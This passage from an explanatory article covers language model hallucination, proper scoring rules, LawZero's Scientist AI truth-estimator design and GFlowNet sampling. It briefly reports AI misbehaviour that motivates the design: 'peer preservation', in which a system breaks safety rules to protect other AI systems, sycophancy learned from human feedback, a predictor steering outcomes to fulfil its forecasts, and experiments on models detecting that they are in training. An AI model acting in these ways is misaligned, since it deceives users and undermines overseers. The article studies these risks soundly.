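# Separate truth estimators and behavioral fixes for language model hallucination

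## What hallucination is and four explanations of it

In artificial intelligence research, a hallucination is a plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact. A language model is a program that generates text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. DeepSeek's chatbot gave a different title, from Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama gave a third, from MIT in 2007. All three titles and years were wrong. The researchers also asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday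 is in the autumn.

Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, use the term more broadly, for any false information that a language model outputs. The narrower definition fits the practical worry better, because a falsehood does most harm when a reader has no reason to doubt it. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 after submitting research that cited invented court cases they had believed were real.

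### How a language model learns to write

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and learns to assign a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. The model can then write sentences by repeatedly choosing a token and adding it to the text so far. In the second stage, post-training, developers adjust the model to answer questions usefully and, among other aims, to hallucinate less. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of sample answers to make the preferred kind more likely.

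Pretraining text has no labels marking it true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the model gets only examples of fluent language and has to approximate their overall distribution. That is enough for it to learn spelling, which follows consistent patterns, but not birthdays, which follow none. OpenAI compares this to a program that sorts photographs of pets. Given enough labeled examples, the program will learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of examples will teach it to predict a pet's birthday from its photograph.

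Kalai and Vempala illustrate the difficulty with a sentence about a named woman who had a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard model that ranks "sandwich" highly after "tuna" is predicting well. But if the same model generates such sentences from scratch, nearly all of them will be false, because very few combinations of person, dish, place and day ever happened.

### Right, wrong and abstained

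A factual question put to a model can end in a right answer, a wrong answer or an abstention, meaning a response that declines to answer or states that the model does not know. Accuracy, the usual headline figure, is the share of right answers among all questions, and it treats the other two outcomes as the same. OpenAI published these results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test made of short factual questions:

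| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, has slightly higher accuracy, but it answered three in four questions wrong, almost three times as many as gpt-5-thinking-mini, its successor. o4-mini was right on about 24% of the questions it attempted, and gpt-5-thinking-mini on about 46%. If a grader gave one point for each right answer and took one off for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

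Luck alone can produce an accuracy gap of this kind. Suppose two models face a thousand questions about birthdays that neither has any information on. One guesses a date each time and gets two or three right, while the other always abstains. The guesser scores higher on accuracy. The error rate alone is no better a measure, because a program that replies "I don't know" to everything never makes an error but is useless. A reader needs at least two of the three shares (correct answers, errors and abstentions) to tell how a model is behaving.

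### Contradicting a document and contradicting the world

Some hallucinations conflict with material that the user supplied. A model summarizing a report might include a figure that isn't in it. Kalai and Vempala call this closed-domain hallucination, and they call falsehoods about the world, such as the dissertation titles, open-domain hallucination. In a related case, the question itself shows that the answer is wrong. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The question contained the word, so the error didn't come from missing knowledge. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that generates intermediate reasoning before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one.

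The distinction matters because anyone who has the source document can check a closed-domain answer against it. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why closed-domain hallucinations must occur, since a developer could in principle filter out every output that the source does not support. Retrieval grounding turns an open-domain question into a closed-domain one by giving the model documents or search results and having it answer from them. The answer can still be wrong if the model departs from the documents or the documents contain errors.

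### Belief, prior and posterior

Much of the disagreement about causes is over whether language models have anything like beliefs, and how good those beliefs are. The Bayesian tradition in statistics and philosophy treats probability as a degree of belief, so someone who is 80% confident in a claim has a degree of belief of 0.8 in it. The prior is the degree of belief before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the degree of belief after updating on it. A language model's "belief" can simply be a probability that researchers extract from it, for instance by having it output a number.

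The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates updating with general relativity, which entails that the Sun bends passing light. Arthur Eddington's expeditions observed the effect during the eclipse of 1919. To put invented numbers on it, suppose that beforehand a physicist had these degrees of belief:

- 0.2 that the theory is true, and so light bends
- 0.3 that the theory is false but light bends anyway
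- 0.5 that the theory is false and light does not bend

The observation rules out the last possibility, so its probability drops to zero. The physicist then scales up the other two by a common factor until they sum to 1 again, which gives 0.4 and 0.6. Belief in the theory has doubled from 0.2 to 0.4. If the physicist had thought it very unlikely that light would bend without relativity, say 0.05 instead of 0.3, the observation would have been more surprising and would have raised belief in the theory further, from 0.2 to 0.8.

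These rules determine how to update a prior, but not which prior to start with. Two people with different priors can see identical evidence and arrive at different posteriors, and Bayesians disagree about which priors are reasonable. Any system built to output posteriors has the same problem.

### Two senses of calibration

The word "calibration" has two meanings in this literature, and confusing them makes some results look paradoxical. Calibration of belief means that stated probabilities match how often the statements turn out true. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time.

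A language model's text is calibrated when the probabilities the model gives to texts match how often such texts occur in its training data. Kalai and Vempala define calibration over pieces of information, so that different wordings of one fact count together. Under their definition, pieces of information that a calibrated model generates with probability z each make up, on average, a fraction z of naturally occurring language.

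A model can meet this standard and still output mostly falsehoods. For example, there might be a thousand equally plausible sentences about people's lunches, of which ten report real lunches. Each of those ten appears once in a million documents, and the other 990 never appear. A model that saw none of the thousand in training, and cannot tell them apart, might give each a probability of one in a hundred million. That is exactly their average frequency, so the calibration of text is perfect. Yet 99% of the lunch sentences this model writes are false. Calibration of belief would require the same model, still unable to tell the sentences apart, to give each a 1% probability of being true. One system could have both, writing each sentence at the frequency that calibration of text requires while rating it almost certainly false.

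Pretraining pushes models toward calibration of text. Kalai and Vempala proved that a model calibrated in this sense must hallucinate at some minimum rate on arbitrary facts, meaning facts with no pattern behind them. Their title, "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate", is easy to misread as a claim about honest forecasters, who can be perfectly calibrated and never assert a falsehood.

### Scoring a forecast

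Calibration of belief is a minimal requirement. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A better measure would reward informative forecasts without giving forecasters a reason to exaggerate. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau took up this problem because forecasters who knew how the Bureau would grade them could do better by "playing the system" than by reporting what they expected. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed what is now called the Brier score, on which lower is better. Its common modern form is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

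Take a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70%. If she reports 70%, her penalty is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 when it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 when it stays dry. By her own belief, the penalty she should expect is

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

If she reports 95% to sound more certain, the penalties become 0.0025 and 0.9025, and she should expect

0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.9025 = 0.2725.

Exaggerating lowers her penalty a little on wet days and raises it a lot on dry ones. In general, a forecaster who believes the probability is p and reports f expects a penalty of p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term reflects the event's uncertainty, which she cannot change. The second term is zero only when she reports what she believes.

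A scoring rule is proper if the forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting her real belief. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call it strictly proper if no other report does as well. The Brier score is strictly proper, but it would not be proper without the squaring. If the penalty were the plain gap, the same forecaster would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 70% and only 0.30 by reporting 100%, so the score would reward her for feigning certainty.

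The Brier score also rewards forecasts for distinguishing rainy occasions from dry ones. Brier scored ten real forecasts from a period when it rained on three of ten occasions. His original formula adds the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for both rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 (best) to 2 and gives double the modern score. The forecasts scored 0.19, while a forecast of 30% on every occasion would have been perfectly calibrated but scored 0.42.

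### Four diagnoses

Pretraining penalizes a language model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that occurred. Gneiting and Raftery list this logarithmic score among the proper scoring rules. But pretraining applies it to predictions of text, so a myth repeated on thousands of pages should get a high probability whether or not it is true. One diagnosis is therefore that a language model has no calibrated belief about what is true, because pretraining never scored one.

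The implied fix is to train a truth estimator, a model that outputs the probability that a given statement is true. Its main proponents are Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and the nonprofit LawZero. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues put such an estimator inside a design called Scientist AI, which they present as a safer alternative to AI agents. They want it to speed up scientific research, check the actions that agents propose, and help people build smarter AI more safely. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), the training target is the posterior, and developers rewrite bare claims in the training data as records that some source asserted them.

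A simpler explanation is that the model lacks the fact. The training text may have mentioned it once or never, or the fact may be newer than the text. This suggests retrieving the fact as a fix. Kalai and Vempala think a database can help even if it contains only facts from the training text, because a model has limited capacity and may not retain what it processed.

Another possible explanation is that the model has a usable belief but its output doesn't express it. Kalai and Vempala cite research in which a model's internal workings, word probabilities or answers to follow-up questions helped identify its hallucinations. If the signal is already there, the remedy is uncertainty-expression fine-tuning, which is further training to make the model state how confident it is.

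Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists after post-training because of incentives. Most tests that developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Their fix is to reward abstention when the model is unsure, both in those tests and in training.

All four explanations can be partly right, even about a single answer. Kalai's birthday may have been rare or absent in DeepSeek-V3's training text. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, which suggests that it was uncertain and spread its probability over many dates, but each reply was a date with no expression of doubt. Under the usual scoring, such a reply has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while an abstention has no chance.

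The two explanations that conflict most sharply are that the model lacks calibrated beliefs and that it has them but doesn't express them. The model's probabilities for different dates might be a fair estimate of what is true, or they might only reflect how often people write each date. If they are a fair estimate, some extra training should get the model to express it in its answers. If they only reflect how people write, a model trained to report them as confidence would be reporting how common an answer is in text, not how likely it is to be true, and the case for a separate estimator becomes much stronger. Which explanation is right may depend on the kind of question.

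## The proposal to train a separate model that estimates whether statements are true

Yoshua Bengio and LawZero developed their truth estimator mainly to keep powerful AI safe, and fewer hallucinations would be a further benefit. They worry most that systems trained to imitate people and achieve results may acquire goals that no designer chose. LawZero's press release for the latest version of the design, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), presents the work as a response to this danger. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of "peer preservation", in which an AI system breaks safety rules to protect other AI systems. This behavior doesn't serve the user's goal and could result from imitating human drives.

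In an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio described honesty as the route to safety, and said that making a system honest requires changing only its training objective and how developers process its data. Honesty here means reporting the probability that the evidence supports, whatever effect the report will have. An honest system can still be wrong, but it should rarely be confident without good evidence. If the design worked, it would therefore also reduce hallucination.

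### Why imitation might leave out belief

Bengio and colleagues use the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" as an example. Its presence in the training text shows only that somebody wrote it. People write such things because they believe them, because they are mistaken, or because it suits them. The researchers are "less interested in whether someone would say X, than whether X is true", but pretraining scores a model only on predicting what people say.

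Instructing the model to be truthful may not solve the problem. Some people who promise to tell the truth lie anyway, and others are sincerely wrong, so a model that accurately imitates how people respond to the request "only make true statements" will produce some falsehoods. The paper concludes that nobody can count on such a model to tell the truth. People's expressed confidence is also a poor guide. A sports pundit may hedge a football forecast to protect his reputation, while someone who knows nothing about football may feel certain that the team with the star player will win. A model that imitates both will copy the hedging and the certainty, neither of which reflects the evidence.

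In statistical terms, the truth of a claim is a latent variable. The data do not show it directly, but it may help explain why people wrote what they did.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that ordinary training makes neural networks overconfident. Several explanations often fit the training data equally well, and the usual objectives do not penalize a network for assigning all the probability to one of them. Suppose two explanations are equally plausible, and a proposed action has a 90% chance of causing harm under the first and a 2% chance under the second. A network that used only the second explanation would estimate the risk at 2%, but a forecaster who considered both would estimate it at 46%, the average of the two.

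These arguments show that pretraining does not require a model to have calibrated beliefs about truth. A model might acquire them anyway, because knowing the facts often helps it predict what people will write. Only experiments can settle whether this happens.

### The 2025 design: a world model and an inference machine

The Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 has two parts. A world model generates theories about what causes what and weights each one by how well it explains the observations and how simple it is. An inference machine then answers each question with a probability, which it calculates by averaging the predictions of all the theories according to their weights.

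Under the preference for simplicity, each additional bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior probability. If the harmful explanation in the example above took ten more bits to state than the harmless one, its prior would be 1,024 times smaller and the averaged risk would drop from 46% to about 2.1%. The answer can therefore depend heavily on the language in which the system writes its theories, because a theory that is short in one language may be long in another. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language an important question and leave it open.

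The proposal has two parts because describing how something works is often much easier than answering questions about it. The rules of the board game Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network. Once a program has the rules, it can generate as many practice games as computing power allows. The researchers expect a world model learned from limited real data to similarly produce unlimited synthetic data for training the inference machine. The inference machine has to be a neural network trained by amortized inference, since nobody can add up the predictions of every possible theory for every question.

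The comparison with Go is less encouraging for the arbitrary facts on which language models often hallucinate. People's birthdays, for example, can't be derived from a compact theory, so a world model couldn't work out a birthday missing from its data. It might still do better by spreading its belief over all the dates instead of choosing one.

The system might also never find the right theory. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to mapping the world's mountains with only an altimeter, since there could be a higher peak anywhere the mapmaker has not visited. If the search misses a good explanation, averaging over the ones it did find can give a confident but wrong answer. As a partial solution, the researchers propose giving the system every existing scientific theory as a candidate.

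The 2025 plan also included a short-term version, in which developers would fine-tune an existing language model to estimate the risks of another system's actions. In the long-term version, they would train the estimator from scratch so that it wouldn't inherit human drives from a model trained to imitate people.

### The 2026 design: from raw text to a probability

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* keeps the posterior as the training target and describes the data much more specifically. The process begins with contextualization, which turns every item of raw text into one of two kinds of record. A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of a program that was actually run, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a particular source said something, and where and when. Anything that does not clearly qualify as a factual observation becomes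 a communication act.

Attributing each statement to its source lets developers use unreliable text without treating it as reliable. Even if a web page is wrong about X, it is true that the page asserted X. The method also works for text that is neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", because "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is either true or false.

The two kinds of record are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. Bengio's team use "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, yet they also want scientific theories that reach the system through people's writing to count as communication acts, so that the model can treat the current consensus as uncertain. They allow designers to label some scientific statements as facts. These decisions matter because the target posterior treats every factual observation as certain, so later evidence cannot lower the probability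 of a faulty measurement recorded as fact. Bengio's team acknowledge that contextualization may introduce rare errors, and they recommend data-quality checks and greater caution in safety-critical uses.

Developers would then train the Predictor on these records. It takes a statement, with or without context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the sample input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. The Predictor has no memory of earlier questions, so the same input should always get the same answer.

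A second trained model, the Explainer, proposes statements that might bear on the answer to a question, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might propose the steps of a proof. If the Predictor rates those steps as likely, it can assign the conjecture a higher probability than it would in a quick initial estimate. The system can average over several sets of these statements and show them to the user with the final probability.

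During training, the Explainer also has to include "X is true" among the possible explanations whenever a record shows that a source asserted X. This requirement is central to the proposal. It makes the Predictor assign a probability to X itself, even if X never appears in a factual observation.

### One sentence, two kinds of training

One of the paper's examples comes from the Flat Earth Society's FAQ, which states that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The idea is meant to replace gravity, with the ground rising to meet a dropped ball.

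An ordinary language model that trains on this sentence will give "9.8" a higher probability after the words "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at". It may also learn from the rest of the page that sentences like this appear on Flat Earth websites, and it will learn from physics textbooks to continue other passages differently. The training score never depends on whether the ground is really accelerating.

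In the 2026 design, contextualization would record that the Flat Earth Society FAQ made this claim in 2025. The claim itself becomes a latent variable, which the Explainer has to propose as one possible reason the statement appeared. Another possible reason is that the people who wrote the FAQ believe the Earth is flat.

Some invented numbers show how the evidence would then count. Suppose the claim starts with a probability of 1%, and the FAQ has a 99% chance of containing the sentence if the claim is true and a 90% chance if it is false. Learning that the FAQ contains the sentence raises the claim's probability only to 1.1%. Now add the measured fact that gravity is slightly stronger at the poles than at the equator. A flat Earth accelerating as a single body should push equally hard everywhere, so suppose this observation had a 0.1% chance if the claim is true and a 99% chance if it is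 false. The probability falls to about 1 in 90,000. A measurement of one ball falling at 9.8 m/s² would have made almost no difference, because both accounts predict it.

Repetition also affects a language model and a truth estimator differently. If a thousand other websites copy the FAQ, a language model gets a thousand more examples of the sentence. A good truth estimator would barely change the probability it assigns to the claim, as long as it inferred that the sites were not independent.

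The evidence is much less one-sided for some claims, such as LawZero's example of a prediction that global average temperatures will rise by at least 1.5°C by 2035. Contextualization would again record who made the prediction and in what setting, but the right output might well be somewhere in the middle of the range.

### Why token probabilities are not probabilities of truth

Language models already calculate probabilities, but LawZero explains that these measure how likely a model is to complete a text in a particular way. Developers therefore cannot simply read them as estimates of whether a statement is true.

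A text's probability therefore depends on its length. A sentence of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 50%, has a total probability of about one in a million, whether or not it is true. The sentence about rain in Montreal and its denial would both have tiny probabilities as texts, but their probabilities as claims about the world must add up to 1. A text's probability also depends on its wording. Any probability given to "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is unavailable to "Australia's capital is Canberra", although the same fact makes both true.

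Bengio and colleagues describe the aim as computing the probabilities of events instead of the probabilities of event descriptions. One can then check an argument by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. If the first step has a 90% chance of being true, and the second has an 80% chance given the first, there is a 72% chance that both are true. Multiplying the token probabilities of the same argument gives the chance that the model would write it in exactly those words.

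A developer can avoid the effects of length and wording by asking a language model whether a claim is true and reading the probability it assigns to the token "true". That probability is still a prediction of the next word, so experiments are needed to measure how closely it matches the facts.

A statement can be about text, such as the statement that a certain document continues with a certain word. A Predictor that accurately estimated the probability that such statements are true could therefore reproduce a language model's next-token probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* argues from this that contextualization loses nothing that ordinary pretraining could have learned. The argument is about what is possible in principle, and the paper does not test whether training can achieve it.

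### The argument that the Predictor would be accurate

Bengio's team call a Predictor accurate if it comes close to the posterior, interprets statements as people intend them, and is rarely confident when the posterior is not. Their argument that training would produce such a model rests on several assumptions:

- At least one theory that the system can express describes the world correctly.
- The data keep adding information about how the world works, and nobody has selected them to mislead.
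- With enough data, the best explanations of what people say will usually involve facts about the world.
- The Predictor learns what the statements mean.
- Further training brings the Predictor's answers close to the posterior on nearly all the questions that people will ask it.

The assumption about facts separates the Predictor from an imitator. It is justified because one fact can explain many reports. If chemists in several countries report that a compound has some property, the simplest explanation is that it does. A model without that fact would need a separate explanation for each report, making it more complex and therefore less favored. This reasoning is strongest when the sources have checked independently. If a thousand pages repeat a mistake from one textbook, the textbook is an equally simple explanation, and the system has to detect that.

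The part of the argument most relevant to hallucination concerns what the paper calls epistemic caution. Let Q be the Predictor's probability for a statement and P the posterior. For a chosen tolerance ρ, the Predictor fails if

Q > 1 − ρ/2 while P < 1 − ρ, or Q < ρ/2 while P > ρ.

With a tolerance of ρ = 0.1, for example, reporting more than 95% when the evidence supports less than 90% is a failure, as is reporting less than 5% when the evidence supports more than 10%. Every failure involves a gap of more than ρ/2 between Q and P. If training eventually makes the gap smaller than that on nearly all questions, failures must become very rare.

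The proof is only a few lines long because it relies almost entirely on the last assumption in the list, which is that training succeeds. The proof then shows that a successfully trained Predictor is seldom overconfident. Neither the assumption nor the proof indicates how much computation successful training would take. Bengio's team also note that the Predictor could remain overconfident on unusual questions, much as a well-established scientific theory can fail when experiments reach conditions that nobody had tested.

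The guarantee also covers only how closely the Predictor matches the posterior, not how closely it matches the truth. More computation would bring the Predictor closer to the posterior, but only better data can bring the posterior closer to the truth. A system that is unsure whether a very large number is prime needs more computing power, because the answer can be calculated, but computing power can't reveal who attended a meeting that left no records. If the surviving evidence is misleading, even a Predictor that matches the posterior exactly will confidently report a falsehood.

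A developer could turn the Predictor's output into verdicts by setting thresholds, for instance "true" above 95%, "false" below 5% and "unknown" in between. When asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates. A Predictor with no information about his birthday should give every date a probability of about 1 in 365. It would therefore label every date "false", which would be wrong for only one of them, and would never label any date "true".

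The Predictor cannot answer an open question by itself. In this example, something else has to propose the dates. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a non-technical overview of the design, and the summary on LawZero's website describes a generator that is accountable to a neutral estimator. The generator can be creative because it does not decide what is true.

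### Objections that Bengio's team consider

Some claims may have no truth value. Philosophers disagree, for example, about whether moral statements can be true or false. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* argues that everyone can agree on whether a certain person said "torture is wrong", so contextualization can record the remark without taking a side. This avoids the problem in the training data, but it remains when the system answers questions. The paper therefore limits its accuracy guarantees to claims with a definite truth value and does not promise that the system would arrive at moral truth.

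A more practical objection is that outside mathematics and the formal sciences, nearly all the data would be communication acts. The training data would seldom contain plain factual statements about history or politics, so the Predictor might not learn how to judge them. The reply is that the Explainer must propose "X is true" whenever someone asserts X, which gives the Predictor practice in every field that people write about. But the Predictor learns only whether treating X as true helps to explain the records, because the data has no labels for whether X was true. Bengio's team describe their assumptions here as premises that developers will have to test.

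The Predictor might also learn the wrong meaning for "X is true", such as "experts would agree with X", which gives the same answer in most cases but not when the experts are wrong. This is a version of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to make sure that a model's answers reflect what it has internally worked out. The paper argues that a wrong meaning would have to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements all at once, and that the true meaning will usually be the simplest one that does. This seems convincing for strange or arbitrary meanings, but less so for "experts would agree", which is also simple and also survives translation. Direct measurements that contradict expert opinion would be the best protection, but they are scarce in many fields.

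Bengio's team do not regard the problem as solved. They accept that the Predictor might have knowledge that never appears in its stated reasons. Bengio (2025) argued in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that such a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie, and that this is enough for safety. It would be a weaker result for someone who wants correct answers, since a model that withholds knowledge is less informative than it could be. The 2026 paper suggests looking for failures by, for example, asking about the same claim both as a fact and as something a person said, or checking that answers stay the same across paraphrases and translations.

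The remaining objection is that exact posteriors are impossible to calculate and real data are finite. Bengio's team agree, and say their guarantees describe what happens with ever more data and computation. In the meantime, they recommend safety margins. If developers knew the Predictor was within 3 percentage points of the posterior, an output of 80% would mean the posterior was between 77% and 83%. This would require a reliable estimate of the error, which the paper leaves to future work.

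### Training without a stake in the outcome

A predictor that can influence events can make its own predictions come true. LawZero's example is a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly on purpose. The 2026 design is meant to prevent this through consequence-invariant training, in which no part of the training rewards the model for the effects of its answers. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of records. If its answers later change the world, developers may add the results to the data for a future model but may not use them to reward or select the current one.

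This requirement also removes a possible cause of false statements. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can teach chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, and the Predictor would not be trained that way.

The Predictor can still forecast what would happen if the system released an answer, and the surrounding software uses these forecasts as a safety check. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%. It then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to serious harm, so the software withholds it and returns the symbol "noprediction". On a harmless question with little evidence either way, the system would normally report an uncertain probability rather than abstain.

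### What LawZero has built so far

The case for the Predictor is so far theoretical. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, as revised in July 2026, reports no experiment with contextualized data or a trained Predictor. It specifies what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it, and it lists tests of contextualization and epistemic caution as future work. In September 2026, *AI Safety* still described the Scientist AI in terms of "design requirements".

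In November 2026, the research list on LawZero's website included one experiment, which used existing language models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it to identify that sentence. The models did this easily, often with perfect accuracy. The result may be relevant to whether AI systems can detect that they are in training, but it is not evidence about whether a Predictor would be accurate.

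Researchers may be able to get some evidence without building the whole system. Bengio's team want to train the real Predictor from scratch, but they suggest that researchers could fine-tune an existing language model on contextualized data with the new training objective. Comparing the result with the same model after ordinary fine-tuning would give a first indication of whether the approach reduces confident errors.

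## How a model can be trained to infer explanations, and what tests have shown

The Predictor would answer some questions by averaging over possible explanations of the evidence. Since 2023, researchers have tested a technique for this kind of averaging on ordinary language models, mostly to improve their reasoning in mathematics and programming. The experiments show that a language model can learn to sample many explanations instead of settling on one, but they give much less evidence on whether the resulting probabilities are right.

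### The probability of a statement as a sum

Let E be the evidence, X the statement in question and z a possible explanation. The probability of X is

P(X | E) = Σ P(z | E) × P(X | z, E),

where the bar means "given" and the sum runs over every explanation z. Each term multiplies the posterior of an explanation by the probability that X is true if that explanation is right. To get the posterior, one multiplies the explanation's prior by the chance of seeing the evidence under it, and then divides by the total of these products for all the explanations.

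Suppose two newspapers report that a bridge is closed, and there are only three possible explanations. The numbers are invented:

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of the two reports | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is closed and both papers saw it | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 83.21% |
| The bridge is open, but one paper erred and the other copied it | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 16.64% |
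| The bridge is open, and both papers erred independently | 0.88 | 0.0001 | 0.000088 | 0.15% |

The prior of 0.88 in the last row covers every case where the bridge is open and the papers check separately. If each paper makes this mistake one time in 100, both make it one time in 10,000.

The three products add up to 0.060088, so the probability of the first explanation is 0.05 divided by this total, or about 0.83. The statement "the bridge is closed" is true only under that explanation, so its probability is also about 0.83.

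### Why nobody can compute the sum exactly

The bridge calculation was easy because the list had three entries. If explanations are sentences, the list is far too long. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of twenty tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but a program would still have to score them all to compute the exact total.

The number of possible causal models grows almost as fast. A simple causal model is a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Two variables allow three such graphs, because the variables can be unconnected or either one can cause the other. Five variables allow 29,281 graphs, ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸, and twenty allow more than 10⁷².

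Scoring a single explanation often takes little computation, since it requires only the prior and the chance of the evidence if that explanation is true. Turning these scores into probabilities is harder because it requires their total over all possible explanations. *PowerFlow* (2026), which trains language models to match a chosen distribution of responses, faces the same problem because the number of possible responses grows rapidly with their length.

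A program can avoid computing the total if it can sample explanations in proportion to their posterior probabilities. It then averages the answers those explanations imply. In the bridge example, about 83 of every 100 samples would be "closed", and the estimate would usually be within a few percentage points of the right answer.

Drawing explanations in the right proportions is difficult. Markov chain Monte Carlo, an older method, starts from one explanation and repeatedly makes small random changes, keeping or rejecting each one so that it eventually visits explanations in those proportions. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, point out that good changes are hard to design for text and that the method may be far too slow to repeat for every new question. Amortized inference does most of the computation in advance, by training a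 network to propose explanations in the right proportions.

### How a missing explanation causes overconfidence

Suppose the sampler never proposes that one newspaper copied the other. The total of the products then falls to 0.050088, and the estimated probability that the bridge is closed rises from 0.83 to 0.998. The estimated chance that the reports are wrong drops from about 1 in 6 to about 1 in 570.

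This happens because probabilities must add up to 1, so the missing explanation's share goes to the remaining ones. At a tolerance of 0.1, the answer would also be a failure of epistemic caution.

Drawing more samples will not help a sampler that has never learned to propose copying, because it will miss copying even in a million draws. More draws do help a sampler that proposes copying at the right rate, which would miss it about 16% of the time in ten draws and about 0.4% in thirty.

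If a sampler omits an explanation, more evidence can make its estimate worse. Suppose ten papers report the closure, and copying would explain all ten reports as well as a real closure would. The posterior would still be about 0.83, because the extra reports don't distinguish a closure from copying. But a sampler whose only alternative to a closure was independent errors would put the chance of ten such errors at less than one in a quintillion, and would assign a probability of almost 1 to the bridge being closed.

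Some omissions are harmless. For example, leaving out the independent errors would change the answer by only about 0.1 percentage points. The dangerous omissions are those of explanations that have a substantial posterior probability but are not the most likely. A method that looks only for the most likely explanation will tend to miss these.

### Generative flow networks

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a neural network that learns to sample objects in proportion to a reward. It builds each object piece by piece, for example a sentence token by token. Developers supply the reward, a score that a program can compute for any finished object. If one object has five times the reward of another, a perfectly trained GFlowNet produces it five times as often.

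To train a model to sample from a posterior, developers can set the reward for each explanation to its prior times the chance of the evidence under that explanation. They don't need to add up these products across all explanations, because only the proportions matter. In the bridge example, the rewards would be 0.05, 0.01 and 0.000088.

The name comes from a comparison with water in a network of pipes. Water enters at one end and leaves through many outlets, one for each finished object. Training tries to make the flow into each junction equal the flow out of it, and the flow through each outlet equal that object's reward. If both conditions hold, a drop that takes each branch with probability equal to that branch's share of the water will reach each outlet with probability proportional to its reward.

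For the bridge, 0.060088 units of water enter the network. At the first junction, 0.05 units flow toward "closed" and 0.010088 toward "open", so the sampler chooses "closed" 83.2% of the time and "open" 16.8%. At the next junction on the "open" side, 0.01 units flow toward copying and 0.000088 toward independent errors, so the sampler chooses copying 99.1% of the time. Copying comes up in 16.8% × 99.1% ≈ 16.6% of all samples, which matches its posterior probability.

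Developers can enforce this with a condition called trajectory balance. If Z is the total flow, q(z) the probability that the network produces z, and R(z) the reward, then Z × q(z) should equal R(z) for every z. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, use it in the form of a squared penalty:

(log Z + log q(z) − log R(z))².

Suppose the network has the right total but proposes copying only once in 1,000 samples. Then Z × q(z) is about 0.00006, when it should be 0.01, and the penalty is about 26. If the network proposed copying 15% of the time, the penalty would be about 0.01. Training reduces the penalty, so it makes the network propose copying more often.

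But the network can do so only if copying comes up during training, because the penalty is computed only for explanations that appear, so developers have to make the network explore. A perfect network would have zero penalty on every explanation, so the training examples can come from any source that gives every explanation some chance of appearing. Hu and colleagues mixed the network's current output with samples drawn at a different level of randomness and with stored samples from earlier in training.

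### Matching a reward and maximizing it

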